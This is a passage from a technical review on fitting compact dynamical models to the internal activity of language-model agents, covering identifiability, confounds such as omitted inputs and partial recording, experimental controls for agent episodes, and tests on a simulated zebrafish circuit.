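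A rule leading from h(t) to h(t+1) therefore exists in principle: decode the whole text from h(t), append the new token and run the model. But this rule is no simpler than the original model, and it may depend on tiny differences. In the example, the two histories might give 3.0000 and 3.0001, which the rule would have to turn into 5 and 4. Compressing the vector to a few variables would probably erase the difference. Decoding the text is also hard. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts exactly using the vectors at every position, and left efficient recovery from the last one to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats computing the inverse efficiently as the real difficulty.

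Sagawa's result matters for any smooth, noise-tolerant rule, which is the kind that system identification can fit. How badly such a rule fails is an empirical question that Markov tests on reasoning traces can address.

### Models with a fixed-size state

Some language models replace ordinary attention with linear attention, whose memory doesn't grow. Park, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *cuDNN Linear Attention*, give the basic version as

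S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t)ᵀ v(t)

o(t) = q(t) S(t)

Here S is a matrix of fixed size, k, v and q are the new token's key, value and query, and o is the output. Adding kᵀv to S stores the value under its key, and multiplying S by a query reads it back. The head in the earlier example needed both stored values because each new token reweighted them. Linear attention can add every token's kᵀv into one running matrix because it omits the softmax that ordinary attention uses to set its weights.

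The price is limited capacity. If two tokens have the same key, a query for it returns the sum of their values, and neither can be recovered. Later versions let old content fade or overwrite it. Gated DeltaNet does both:

S(t) = α S(t−1) + β kᵀ(v − α k S(t−1))

where α sets how much survives and β how strongly the new value replaces the old one.

These models fit the textbook assumptions much better because the state has a fixed size, the same rule applies at every step, and the next state depends only on the current state and the new token. For given values of α, β, k and v, the update is linear in S, so a layer resembles a switching linear model in which the token selects the linear rule. The network as a whole is still nonlinear because the keys and values in higher layers depend on the states of lower ones.

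A fixed-size state can still be large. A model with 36 layers and 32 heads per layer, each with a 128 × 128 matrix, would have a state of about 19 million numbers. Most agents also won't have a state that is entirely fixed in size. Park and colleagues describe recent open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and the Qwen3.8 family, as hybrids that keep a few layers of ordinary attention. The exact state of these models has a fixed-size part and a growing part.

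### The text-only baseline

Given the weights and the complete text of an episode, anyone can recompute the agent's internal states by replaying the text through the model. When Qasim and colleagues removed the cache and recomputed everything, six models produced exactly the same 30 tokens as before. The models always took the most probable token, so sampling did not affect the result. Researchers can therefore study an agent's internal activity even if nobody recorded it at the time, as long as they have everything the model read and wrote, including any reasoning that the scaffold later deleted.

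It also follows that the internal state adds no information about the future to what the text already contains:

P(future | text, X) = P(future | text)

Suppose a fitted model uses an agent's activity over ten turns to predict that the episode will fail. The obvious comparison is a predictor given only the text of those turns. If it does equally well, the latent variables have added nothing to the prediction and may just be tracking something visible, such as the number of error messages so far.

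No method can beat the best possible text-only predictor, because a text-only predictor can replay the text through the agent's own model, which reproduces its internal activity. The useful comparison is between predictors with similar amounts of training data and computation. A model of the internal activity could then predict better, because the agent has already done much of the work of interpreting the text. A small classifier that counts words would be too weak a baseline, so the comparison should include a capable language model that reads the transcript.

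Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem is another reason to make this comparison. If the last vector almost always identifies the whole prompt, a sufficiently flexible decoder could extract anything the text implies, whether or not the agent had worked it out. Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence that the agent represents a variable in a form it can use. Beating the baseline wouldn't settle whether it does, because the comparison measures only prediction.

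### Coordinates and eigenvalues

Even with perfect data, an analyst can't recover every number in a latent model. Take a linear model with state x, input u and observation y:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Now describe the same state with different variables, z = Mx, where M is any invertible matrix. Substituting x = M⁻¹z gives

z(t+1) = MAM⁻¹ z(t) + MB u(t)

y(t) = CM⁻¹ z(t)

This model produces exactly the same observations from the same inputs, so no record of them can favour one version over the other.

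Suppose that one analyst finds two variables in an agent, calls them "commitment" and "surprise", and reports that each fades on its own:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t)

A second analyst uses z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂, and gets

z₁(t+1) = 0.9 z₁(t) − 0.4 z₂(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.5 z₂(t)

The −0.4 comes entirely from the choice of variables, so the second analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that surprise suppresses commitment. A single entry of a fitted matrix has no meaning unless something outside the fit determines the coordinates.

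The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5 in both versions. In general, MAM⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as A, because

det(MAM⁻¹ − λI) = det(M) det(A − λI) det(M⁻¹) = det(A − λI)

Both analysts would therefore agree that one pattern loses a tenth of its strength per turn and the other loses half. They would also agree on what each pattern looks like in the residual stream and on how the observations respond to an input, since CAᵏB is the same in both versions. If nonlinear changes of variable are allowed, they would agree on much less, but still on the number of fixed points and the eigenvalues at each one.

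### What the visited states can reveal

Different rules can also fit equally well because the record covers too little of the system's behaviour, as with the cylinder flow. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, measured this effect on Lorenz-84, a simplified model of the atmosphere. Changing one parameter can make the model settle at a fixed point, cycle or behave chaotically without changing the form of its equations. They gave SINDy a library containing the right terms and scored the recovered equations from 0 to 1. With data from the fixed point, the score never exceeded 0.25, even with 10,000 measurements. With data from large cycles or chaos, it reached at least 0.99 with about 2,100 measurements. With data from a small cycle, it levelled off at about 0.64 and reached 1 only when the library contained no wrong terms.

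SINDy predicted held-out data perfectly on two of the five small-cycle records even with libraries that contained none of the true terms. Accurate prediction on similar data therefore doesn't show that an equation is right.

There is a cheap way to check for this problem before fitting. Let Θ(x) be the list of candidate terms evaluated at x. Two equations with coefficients a and b have an average squared difference over the visited states of

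(a − b)ᵀ G (a − b)

where G is the average of Θ(x)Θ(x)ᵀ. If the smallest eigenvalue of G is zero, some pair of different equations agrees at every visited state, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. If it is small but positive, more data or less noise can help.

Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, prove stricter limits for analysts who don't restrict the rule to a short library. If they assume only that the rule is continuous, one run identifies it only if the run comes arbitrarily close to every possible state. Smoother rules need less coverage, but a conserved quantity still prevents identification. If some quantity g stays at the value g₀ throughout a run, adding any multiple of (g − g₀) to the rule changes nothing in that run. An agent's task instructions act as a conserved quantity. They stay the same throughout an episode,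 so no single episode can show how the rule depends on them.

Unlike with the weather, researchers can run an agent for as many episodes as their budget allows. They can vary the task, or restart an episode from the middle with a different tool result, to reach states that ordinary runs miss.

### When switching models are identifiable

Researchers have proved conditions under which the data determine a switching model's regimes. In the simplest case, the analyst observes the state directly and switches don't depend on it. For this case, *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves that models with Gaussian transitions are identifiable if no two regimes have the same rule and the mean and covariance of the next state are analytic functions of the current one. (Analytic functions, which include linear ones, are so smooth that their values in any small region determine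 them everywhere.) *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) extends the theory to states that depend on several past steps.

An agent's regimes would probably depend on its state, and the state may be hidden. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) covers this harder case. Its example is a video of a ball bouncing in a box, where the state is the ball's position and each regime is one of four velocities. Its main conditions are below, with how they might apply to an agent.

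| Condition | Application to an agent |
|---|---|
| A smooth, invertible map produces each observation from the state and fresh random noise | Doubtful: much of the residual stream outside the state reflects topic and wording, which persist between turns |
| Within a regime, the next state is Gaussian around an analytic function of the present one, with independent noise in each variable | Doubtful: a tool result can move the state abruptly, and the model has no term for external inputs |
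| In some region of the state space, every regime is more likely to continue than to end | Plausible for plans that last many turns |
| For each regime, some history ending at the same state makes that regime the most probable | Plausible if the regimes have clearly different rules |
| Each regime has a variable in which its noise is at least as large as in any other regime; if regimes tie, none has a mean that is a weighted average of the others' | Unknown |
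| In at least one regime, near some state, small changes in the state lead to distinct next states | Plausible: one regime is enough |

If the number of regimes is unknown, the switching probabilities must also be analytic functions of the state. The data then determine the state up to a change of coordinates z = Mx + b and the regimes up to relabeling.

Under the theorem, two models that meet the conditions and predict exactly the same distribution of observations are the same model apart from coordinates and labels. The theorem can't show that an agent has regimes, and a switching model will still fit a smooth system such as the two-attractor example. Identifiability also assumes that the analyst knows the distribution exactly, but a finite set of episodes gives only an estimate of it.

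### Delay embedding

If one measurement doesn't reveal the state, several successive ones might. In the thermostat example, one reading of 20 degrees doesn't show whether the heater is on, but the next reading does, if the outdoor temperature is known. Delay embedding generalises this by using a stack of recent measurements as the state:

(y(t), y(t−1), …, y(t−k+1))

Takens's theorem states that, for almost any smooth measurement, different states give different stacks of k successive measurements if k is at least 2d + 1, where d is the dimension of the set on which the system moves. The next stack is then a function of the present one. Shumaylov and colleagues trace their work to this result, which recovers the shape of a system's dynamics from a single run but not the equation behind it.

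The theorem requires a deterministic system, noise-free measurements and a finite d. An agent doesn't meet the first requirement, because it samples its tokens at random and receives tool results from outside. Some versions of the theorem allow for recorded inputs, but the analyst then has to include those inputs in the analysis. Short episodes also limit the data. If d were 10 and the analyst measured one number per turn, each stack would need 21 turns, and an episode of 50 turns would supply only 30 overlapping stacks. Measuring several quantities per turn would reduce the number of turns each stack needs.

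If its tokens are treated as measurements, a language model already predicts the next measurement from past ones. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes it as a rule that predicts the next token from roughly the last 100,000. Delay embedding would be useful for an agent only if a much shorter history of a few internal variables predicted nearly as well.

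### The case for a small closed description

The argument that an agent has such a description needs four premises.

1. *A few features of the history are enough to predict what the agent will do.*

The best support comes from Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built large tables with a row for each opening text and columns for possible continuations, and filled them with the model's scores for the next token. If a table has rank d, d numbers per opening text determine all the scores in that text's row. The tables for a wide range of models were close to low rank. Golowich and colleagues could also continue a text for 15 tokens by combining the model's outputs on unrelated nonsense text.

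A "low" number of dimensions can still be very large, however. For the open model OLMo-7b, the contribution of the i-th dimension, as measured by its singular value, fell roughly as i^−0.536. Because this is faster than i^−0.5, a fixed number of dimensions can reach a given accuracy, however large the table. But if this pattern continued indefinitely, capturing 90% of the table's total squared size would take about 40 trillion dimensions. Approximations with up to 500 dimensions did predict the next token increasingly well on average, but they could still be wrong about rare tokens that decide whether a task succeeds.

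Exact recall is the clearest example. Suppose an agent reads 50 pages, each with an eight-digit booking code, and learns only at the end which code it needs. Until then, its state must preserve all 50 codes, which takes about 1,330 bits. Ten variables, each accurate to 1%, can hold only about 66 bits. The transformer's cache can hold all the codes, and attention can retrieve the right one when the agent needs it. A reduced model could still describe the agent's plan and look up the codes in the transcript. That might be useful, but it would no longer be a closed description in a few variables.

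2. *Those features determine their own next values, given the new input.*

Golowich and colleagues prove this for models whose tables have exactly low rank. Such a model is equivalent to

w(t) ~ softmax(B(t) x(t−1))

x(t) = A(w(t), t) x(t−1)

where w(t) is the token and x(t) has d variables. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this equivalence. But real models only have approximately low rank, and small errors can accumulate over an episode. The system is also much less compact than it looks, since each token has its own matrix at each step. With 100 variables and 100,000 possible tokens, that makes a billion numbers per step.

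Ordinary training doesn't push a transformer towards a compact summary either. Oomerjee and colleagues argue that it encourages the cache to keep details that later predictions don't need. An agent might therefore recompute its plan from the transcript at every turn. The plan could look like a slowly changing variable even though nothing carried it from one turn to the next, and editing the transcript could change it at once.

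3. *A few numbers capture what matters in each tool result.*

Unless the results can be summarised, the state might be small but the rule would need thousands of tokens as input. The effect of a result depends on what the agent was trying to do, even when the result seems easy to summarise, such as "the test passed". "File not found" is bad news for an agent that needs the file and good news for one that has just deleted it. The summary may therefore have to depend on the agent's state, and in the worst case on details that only the cache contains. Leaving the results out altogether would bias the fitted rule.

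4. *The same variables and rule apply across episodes.*

Even though the weights are the same in every episode, different episodes may need different reduced models. Two tasks can lead the agent through different parts of its state space, where different variables matter. A rule that accurately describes coding episodes could be useless for booking travel. The low-rank results don't rule this out, since the equivalent model's matrices may change at every step. Restricting the claim to one type of task makes the premise more plausible, but the rule could then fail in unfamiliar situations, which is often when an operator would most want a warning.

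## Confounds that imitate internal dynamics

A fitted model can appear to capture a compact rule inside an agent when the pattern comes from an outside source, called a confound. Slowly changing tool results, the growing length of the text, and the choice of which numbers to record can all make the agent's activity look persistent. Much of the work on separating confounds from dynamics comes from neuroscience, where researchers have the same problem and far less access to the system.

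### Omitted inputs

Suppose that x is an agent's doubt about its plan and u is how bad the news is in each tool result:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t)

u(t+1) = 0.9 u(t) + noise

Without new input, the agent's doubt halves every turn. The time a disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its size, a common measure of memory, is therefore about 1.4 turns. The news the agent receives changes more slowly, because a broken test suite tends to stay broken for a while.

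An analyst who records only x, and regresses each value on the one before, gets

0.5 + Cov(x, u)/Var(x) ≈ 0.97

The second term is the bias from omitting u. After several turns of bad news, x is high and the next result is also likely to be bad, so the regression attributes u's effect to x. A coefficient of 0.97 implies a memory of about 28 turns, so a system with a short memory looks like a near-perfect integrator, which adds up its inputs and keeps the total.

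This model explains 93% of the variation in x one step ahead, so the problem can't be detected from the quality of the fit. But the model fails to predict the effect of an intervention. It predicts that 70% of a push to x remains after ten turns, when the true figure is 0.1%.

Adding u as a regressor restores the coefficient to 0.5, but the correction is only as good as the analyst's measurement of u. If the measurement error varies as much as u does, the coefficient falls only to 0.88, which still implies a memory of seven or eight turns. Any short numerical summary of a tool result is likely to be a similarly crude measurement.

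A longer record of x alone doesn't separate the system's dynamics from the input's. If the system's own coefficient is a and the input's is b, the regression gives (a + b)/(1 + ab), which is the same if a and b are swapped. Including earlier values of x recovers both coefficients, 0.5 and 0.9, but not which one belongs to the system. A forgetful agent with slowly changing input produces the same record as a persistent agent with fast-changing input. LFADS infers missing inputs from the recorded activity, so which explanation it returned would depend on its default assumptions about inputs.

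*Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2024) describes the same problem in the brain. When someone's hand follows a target that moves up and down on a screen once a second, activity in the motor cortex, which controls movement, also repeats every second. A model that doesn't include the target may attribute this rhythm to the cortex's own dynamics, although slowing the target would slow the rhythm.

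IPSID fits a linear model to neural activity, behaviour and measured inputs together. It first finds the part of past activity and past inputs that helps predict future behaviour, after removing what future inputs explain. An optional second stage models the remaining neural activity. In a simulated brain with four state variables, two of which drove behaviour, IPSID recovered the eigenvalues of the dynamics driving behaviour with an error below 0.1%. Three other methods, which left out the input, the behaviour or both, had errors of at least 75%. The method that included the input but left out behaviour failed because it used its limited number of state variables to model activity unrelated to the behaviour. A method applied to an AI agent could miss the agent's plan for the same reason.

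IPSID assumes linear dynamics and measured inputs, and Vahidi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure every input to a brain region. Their later method, *BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025), replaces the linear model with recurrent networks and also trains them to forecast activity, but it still accounts only for measured inputs. An agent's log contains all of the agent's inputs, but as text, which again has to be summarised.

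### Cancelling inputs by repetition

If a system can repeat the same task many times, the analyst may not need to measure the input at all. Let every run i receive the same input u(t), along with random disturbances e of its own:

x_i(t+1) = A x_i(t) + u(t) + e_i(t)

Averaging over many runs removes the disturbances but leaves the input. Subtracting this average from each run then removes the input, so the residual r, a run's deviation from the average, follows

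r_i(t+1) = A r_i(t) + e_i(t)

and an ordinary regression on the residuals estimates A. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2021), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, applied this idea to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques that reported decisions by moving their eyes. The average activity rotated strongly during the eye movements. The residuals showed stable dynamics which, according to the paper, imply that inputs from other areas drove the rotation. Mante adds that the fitted residual dynamics predict the effects of small interventions, so experimenters can test them.

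The method assumes that the inputs are the same in every run. Suppose that in the doubt example part of the news is private to each run and varies as much as the random disturbances. The regression on residuals then gives 0.84 instead of 0.5. Two runs of an agent on the same task soon make different tool calls and get different results, so their private inputs could easily vary more than this. Researchers can reduce this error by saving an episode at one turn and restarting it many times with the same next tool result. At first the copies differ only in the random choice of tokens, but the comparison is valid only until they start making different tool calls.

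Controlling the inputs doesn't always separate their effects from internal dynamics either. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* examines how the same sensory evidence leads to different choices in different contexts. Its analyses of brain data cannot yet show whether context changes the recurrent dynamics or the way the evidence enters them.

### Unrecorded variables

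In a hypothetical row of twenty units, each unit passes its value to the next at every turn, the first takes in a new input, and the last value drops out. No unit holds a value for more than one turn, and every eigenvalue of the system is zero. If an analyst records only the sum of the twenty values and the inputs are random, regressing the sum on its previous value gives a coefficient of 0.95, because successive sums share 19 of their 20 terms. In the fitted model, each input fades gradually, with a memory of about 19 turns, but in the real system an input counts fully for twenty turns and then vanishes.

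An agent whose scaffold kept only the last twenty tool results would work much like this chain. Each result would move one place back every turn until it fell out of the context, and an analyst might mistake the length of the window for a property of some internal variable.

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this confusion on simulated networks that add up a signal over time. One network kept the total in a line attractor, while the other passed the signal along a chain with shortcuts from every stage to the last. They recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well and had one pattern that decayed more than 64 times as slowly as the next slowest, although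 only the first network contained such a pattern.

Unlimited data wouldn't remove the error. Qian and colleagues prove that if the number of recorded units stays fixed while the chain gets longer, the largest fitted eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach zero, as in a line attractor. A small model can't form a chain long enough to hold the signal, so it can match the recording only with an eigenvalue near 1. The usual practice of choosing the fewest latent variables that explain most of the variation makes this error more likely.

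They also found that partial recording does little harm if the eigenvectors of the connection matrix are orthogonal. The fitted decay rates then stay within the range of the true ones, and a nearly perfect line attractor still looks like one. A fitted line attractor is therefore weak evidence of a real one, since a long chain can also produce it.

Several obvious fixes failed. Qian and colleagues gave the fitted network extra hidden units to stand in for the unrecorded ones, but the mismatch persisted. Delay embedding didn't separate the chain from the line attractor. In nonlinear networks, four fitting methods all recovered the wrong attractors, including cycles that the original network didn't have.

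Recording more units helps, but slowly. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo et al., 2025) reports that, in a toy model with one latent variable, the error in the estimated growth rate is proportional to the variable's timescale and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded units. A variable that changes ten times as slowly therefore needs a hundred times as many units for the same error. A commitment that an agent holds for most of an episode would be among the hardest things to measure from a partial record.

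Partial recording can also make the correction for omitted inputs less accurate. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* describes how an input reaches both recorded and unrecorded neurons, and how the unrecorded neurons then pass the signal to the recorded ones. A regression that includes the input can count this delayed, indirect effect as a direct effect of the input, which puts some of the system's own dynamics in the input term.

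An analyst can record every unit of an open-weight agent, so partial recording is a choice, such as reading one layer at the last token and keeping ten components. The analyst can check how this choice affects the fit by refitting with more layers, token positions and components. A slow eigenvalue that shrinks as these are added probably came from the omissions.

A stronger test is to disturb the system directly, which Qian and colleagues consider the obvious way to validate an attractor. The choice of disturbance greatly affects how many are needed. *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (Müller, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 neurons driven by three latent variables whose dynamics had eigenvectors far from orthogonal. Its method repeatedly fitted a model and mostly pushed along the directions that would excite each of the model's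 slow patterns. This method needed 19 pushes to reach the accuracy that random pushes reached in 1,000, while two existing methods needed 116 and 313. However, the simulation recorded every neuron, so it doesn't show that well-chosen pushes can make up for recording only some of them.

### Smooth and drifting series

Principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to compress data to the directions in which they vary most, can itself create orderly patterns when the data change slowly.

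The cleanest case is a random walk, in which every step adds an independent random change to the current position. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk of n steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position along the k-th component traces

cos(πkt/n)

and this component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variation. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

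An episode of 50 turns in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers has few enough turns, relative to its dimensions, for this effect to appear. If the agent's activity followed a random walk, the first component would still move steadily from one end of its range to the other. The second would leave its starting value, reach the opposite extreme halfway through and come back. These patterns would not be evidence of progress or exploration, though an analyst might give the components those names. Plotting one against the other gives a smooth arc on which every point determines the next, so a fitted rule would predict almost perfectly. The real next step is unpredictable, and the rule appears to predict it only because the analyst computed the components from the whole episode, including the steps being predicted.

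The theorem requires the random changes to spread over many more directions than there are steps, and changes in a residual stream may be more concentrated. On the other hand, the activity doesn't have to be a pure random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that a walk with a weak pull towards the origin behaves like a free one at first. If the pull is 1% per turn, this phase lasts roughly 50 turns, which could be the whole episode.

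Shinn (2023) showed that oscillating principal components also arise from smooth signals and from signals shifted in time. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on that work, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that very different datasets can therefore have similar principal components. They add that more specialised methods have the same weakness. For example, jPCA, which looks for rotations, can find them where none exist.

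*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains how the time shifts do this. Suppose that many series contain the same bump z(t), each with its own height a and small delay or advance τ. Then each series is approximately

a z(t + τ) ≈ a z(t) + aτ z′(t)

where z′ is the bump's rate of change. PCA finds two patterns over time, the bump and its rate of change, although there was only one signal. The same would happen to an analyst who took one measurement per turn from many episodes and looked for shared patterns over time, if some episodes reached the decisive step a few turns earlier than others.

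The best safeguard is to compute the components from some episodes and test the forecasts on others. Independent random walks have no directions in common, so their arcs should disappear in the new episodes. But a trend that every episode shares will still appear in them, and agents have at least one such trend because their context keeps growing.

Shuffling the order of the turns is a weaker check because it destroys all smoothness, so even a random walk will look more predictable than its shuffled copy. A fairer comparison uses artificial series that are as smooth as the real ones. *Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain* describes a standard way to make them by splitting each series into waves of different frequencies, shifting every wave by a random amount and adding them up again. This keeps the autocorrelation, which is how strongly a series resembles itself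 a few steps earlier. Using the same random shifts for all the series also keeps the correlations between them. If a switching model fits the artificial data as well as the real data, its regimes probably describe only smoothness.

This recipe can't show whether an oscillation is real, because the artificial series have the same strength as the original at each frequency. An oscillation has to be tested against noise that drifts slowly but has no preferred frequency. *Monte Carlo SSA* applied this test to two historical temperature records and found that earlier analyses had considerably overestimated the evidence for climate cycles lasting years or decades.

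Smoothness also produces false correlations between unrelated series. If two independent series each have an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9 from one turn to the next, 50 turns carry about as much information on their correlation as five independent measurements would. Chance alone then gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.44, compared with 0.14 for 50 independent measurements. A correlation of 0.5 between an internal variable and a measure of goal drift would therefore not be unusual even if the two were unrelated. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, warn that the problem is serious when analysts examine many persistent series at once, including with PCA. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so some will correlate with almost any slow trend by chance.

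A simple control is to correlate the internal variable from one episode with the drift score from another. If mismatched pairs correlate as strongly as matched pairs, the variable provides no information specific to the episode it came from.

### Feedback

So far the input has been independent of the system, but an agent largely chooses its own inputs. Suppose that x is now the agent's suspicion that a bug is in a particular file. The more it suspects the file, the more it searches there, and the more supporting evidence it finds:

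x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) + noise

u(t) = 0.4 x(t)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise. The suspicion lasts mostly because of the loop through the environment. Adding u as a regressor, which fixed the earlier example, doesn't work here because u is always 0.4 times x. A model with an internal coefficient of 0.5 and an input effect of 1 therefore fits exactly as well as one with an internal coefficient of 0.9 and no input effect.

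Feedback can also hide persistence. An agent with an internal coefficient of 0.9 that always looks for evidence against its current belief might have an overall coefficient of 0.5.

The value 0.9 is right for predicting ordinary runs, where the loop will still be present, but wrong for predicting what happens if the tool results change.

Engineers separate the two effects by adding their own random changes to the input. These changes must be large enough to give a precise estimate of the input's effect. If the true effect is 1 and there are 1,000 turns of data, random changes a tenth as large as the other disturbances give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.3. Changes as large as the disturbances reduce the standard error to about 0.03.

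Random changes to the input also help with lasting disturbances. A difficult task may push x up for many turns, and the agent's searches will react to x, so the input becomes correlated with the disturbance and an ordinary regression misestimates the input's effect. The researcher's random changes are independent of the task's difficulty, so comparing turns with and without them still gives the effect of the input.

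### Controls for agent episodes

Researchers can do this with an agent by replaying saved episodes. They restart an episode just before a tool result, replace the result, and measure how long the internal effect lasts. To find where the persistence comes from, they run the rest of the episode under two conditions: live, where tool results depend on the agent's new actions, and frozen, where the agent gets the results from the original run whatever it does. With the suspicion example's numbers, 59% of the initial effect remains after five turns when the results are live and 3% when they are frozen.

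Freezing the tool results still leaves a second loop, because the agent reads its own earlier messages. The researcher can cut this loop by also forcing the agent to reproduce its original messages. Any remaining effect must then come from the altered result itself, which is still in the context. But the frozen text can contradict the altered result. If the new result shows that a file exists and the agent's next message says it is missing, the agent is reacting to an inconsistency that wouldn't occur in an ordinary run.

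Differences in topic and wording between episodes can make an internal variable appear to have memory when it has none. Suppose the variable has a different average in each episode, because one task concerns tax forms and another web servers, and varies randomly around that average from turn to turn. If the variance between episodes is nine times the variance within them, regressing each turn's value on the previous turn's value across all episodes gives a coefficient of 0.9. Subtracting each episode's average removes this effect but biases the coefficient downward, because the average includes later turns. If the true coefficient is 0.9, the estimate is about 0.05 too low in episodes of 50 turns and about 0.27 too low in episodes of ten.

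Topics also change within an episode, so analysts need further controls for the text. They can include simple features such as the tool's name, the length of its result and the number of errors so far, or check whether the internal variable improves on the predictions of a text-only model. The text-only comparison can control for too much, because a sufficiently powerful model would make real dynamics look like effects of the text. Paraphrasing the tool results is a more direct test, since a variable that represents the plan should change little when only the wording changes.

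Context length and token positions increase with every turn. Any activity that depends on them will drift throughout the episode, and a fitted model may represent this drift as a slowly growing commitment. Adding length as a regressor won't help much if it is almost perfectly correlated with the turn number. Researchers can separate the two by inserting irrelevant text, so that the context at the fifth turn of one run is as long as the context at the thirtieth turn of another. The padding may distract the agent, so several kinds are worth trying. Another control keeps the length fixed and changes the order of earlier messages that don't depend on each other. A variable that tracks only the amount of text should hardly change.

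Many scaffolds also compact the context when it fills up, replacing old messages with a summary. The internal state then jumps because the text has changed, and a switching model may classify the jump as a new regime. Compaction can also look like forgetting if the summary omits the agent's plan, or like robust internal memory if the summary restates it. Researchers should record each compaction as an input. They can also trigger compaction at randomly chosen turns and compare summaries that mention the plan with summaries that don't. Random timing matters because compaction otherwise happens only in long episodes, which may differ from short ones in other ways.

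Averaging over episodes of different lengths can create trends that no single episode contains. Suppose that 50 successful runs have a constant doubt of 2 and end at turn 15, and that 50 failing runs have a constant doubt of 6 and continue to turn 50. Average doubt is 4 through turn 15 and 6 afterwards, although doubt never changed in any run. A failure predictor can also exploit the difference in length, because every run in this dataset that reaches turn 16 fails.

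Rescaling every run to go from 0% to 100% worsens the confounding by run length, because knowing that turn 10 is 20% of the way through reveals that the run will last 50 turns. A fair test compares runs that are still going at the same turn, using only information available by then. For finished runs, matching successes and failures by total length is a useful further check, but the matched successes will be unusually slow, so the results may not hold for typical successes.

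## Tests on simulated systems with known equations

When researchers simulate a system, they know its true equations and can score a fitted model against them. Several recent studies did this with systems that receive inputs and act on them, as an agent does. In most of these studies, some models predicted the data very well but had the wrong dynamics.

### A simulated zebrafish

Young zebrafish turn and swim to follow stripes that move past them. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, Google, 2026) used a simulated larva whose brain circuit reproduces this reflex. The study covers 36 units in three groups. Eight early units each receive one visual signal and keep a fading memory of it. They drive 24 middle units, which have no memory of their own, and these drive four command units, which change slowly and steer the fish. A flag records whether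 the fish is swimming. While it swims, the early units update a fifth as fast, which filters out the motion the fish itself creates.

The dataset has 400,000 samples, one per simulated millisecond, from four patterns of stripes. In one pattern both eyes saw outward motion, and in another both saw inward motion. In the other two, one eye saw outward motion and the other inward. The researchers trained models on three patterns and kept the fourth to test generalisation. Each model had to run for 256 steps on its own predictions while receiving the true visual signals and swimming flag.

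Before any model was fitted, the visual signals were removed from the true circuit. Its predictions were then worse than those of a baseline that repeats each unit's last value. Without input, the circuit's activity decays to rest, but in the data the moving stripes kept it active. Anyone who ranked models by their prediction error without inputs would therefore have rejected the correct one. With the inputs restored, the true circuit's error fell to the limit of numerical precision.

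The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write programs for the rule that gives the next state. An automated search trained each program, scored its predictions and chose which programs Gemini should modify next, up to a limit of 500. They ran the search once with no information about the circuit and once with hints about its structure. The best model from each search had these errors (activity runs from 0 to 1):

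| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, held-out pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Error in response to a push, fish at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Error in response to a push, fish swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The error in connections measures how far the model differs from the true circuit in how strongly each unit's next value depends on each unit's current value.

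On familiar patterns, the model without hints beat standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten. On the held-out pattern, its error was about 2,800 times as large. The model had made the middle units depend on their own past values, which they don't, and gave little weight to the early units that drive them. This probably worked on the familiar patterns because a middle unit's last value predicted its next one well.

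Choosing the model with the best score made the problem worse. Among the 50 best models from the search without hints, the median error was 0.00009 on familiar patterns and about 0.008 on the held-out pattern. The top-scoring model's error on the held-out pattern was 17 times the group's median for that pattern. The connections were wrong throughout the group, with a median error of 7.58, compared with 0.34 for the 50 best models from the search with hints.

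Lueckmann and colleagues measured connections with every input at zero and all 36 units at the same value. Apart from complete rest, such states probably never occurred in the data, so some of the error in the connection scores may reflect poor extrapolation. This objection doesn't apply to the failure on the held-out pattern.

The study also didn't test the hints in Gemini's prompt separately, so the wiring map that the paper emphasises might not have been enough on its own. The map shows which connections exist, but not their strengths or signs. The prompt also specified which units have memory, which visual signal drives which early unit, and that the swimming flag changes how the early units update. It ruled out all 576 possible connections among the middle units, where the other model had put its false memory.

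### Hidden gates in a nerve cell

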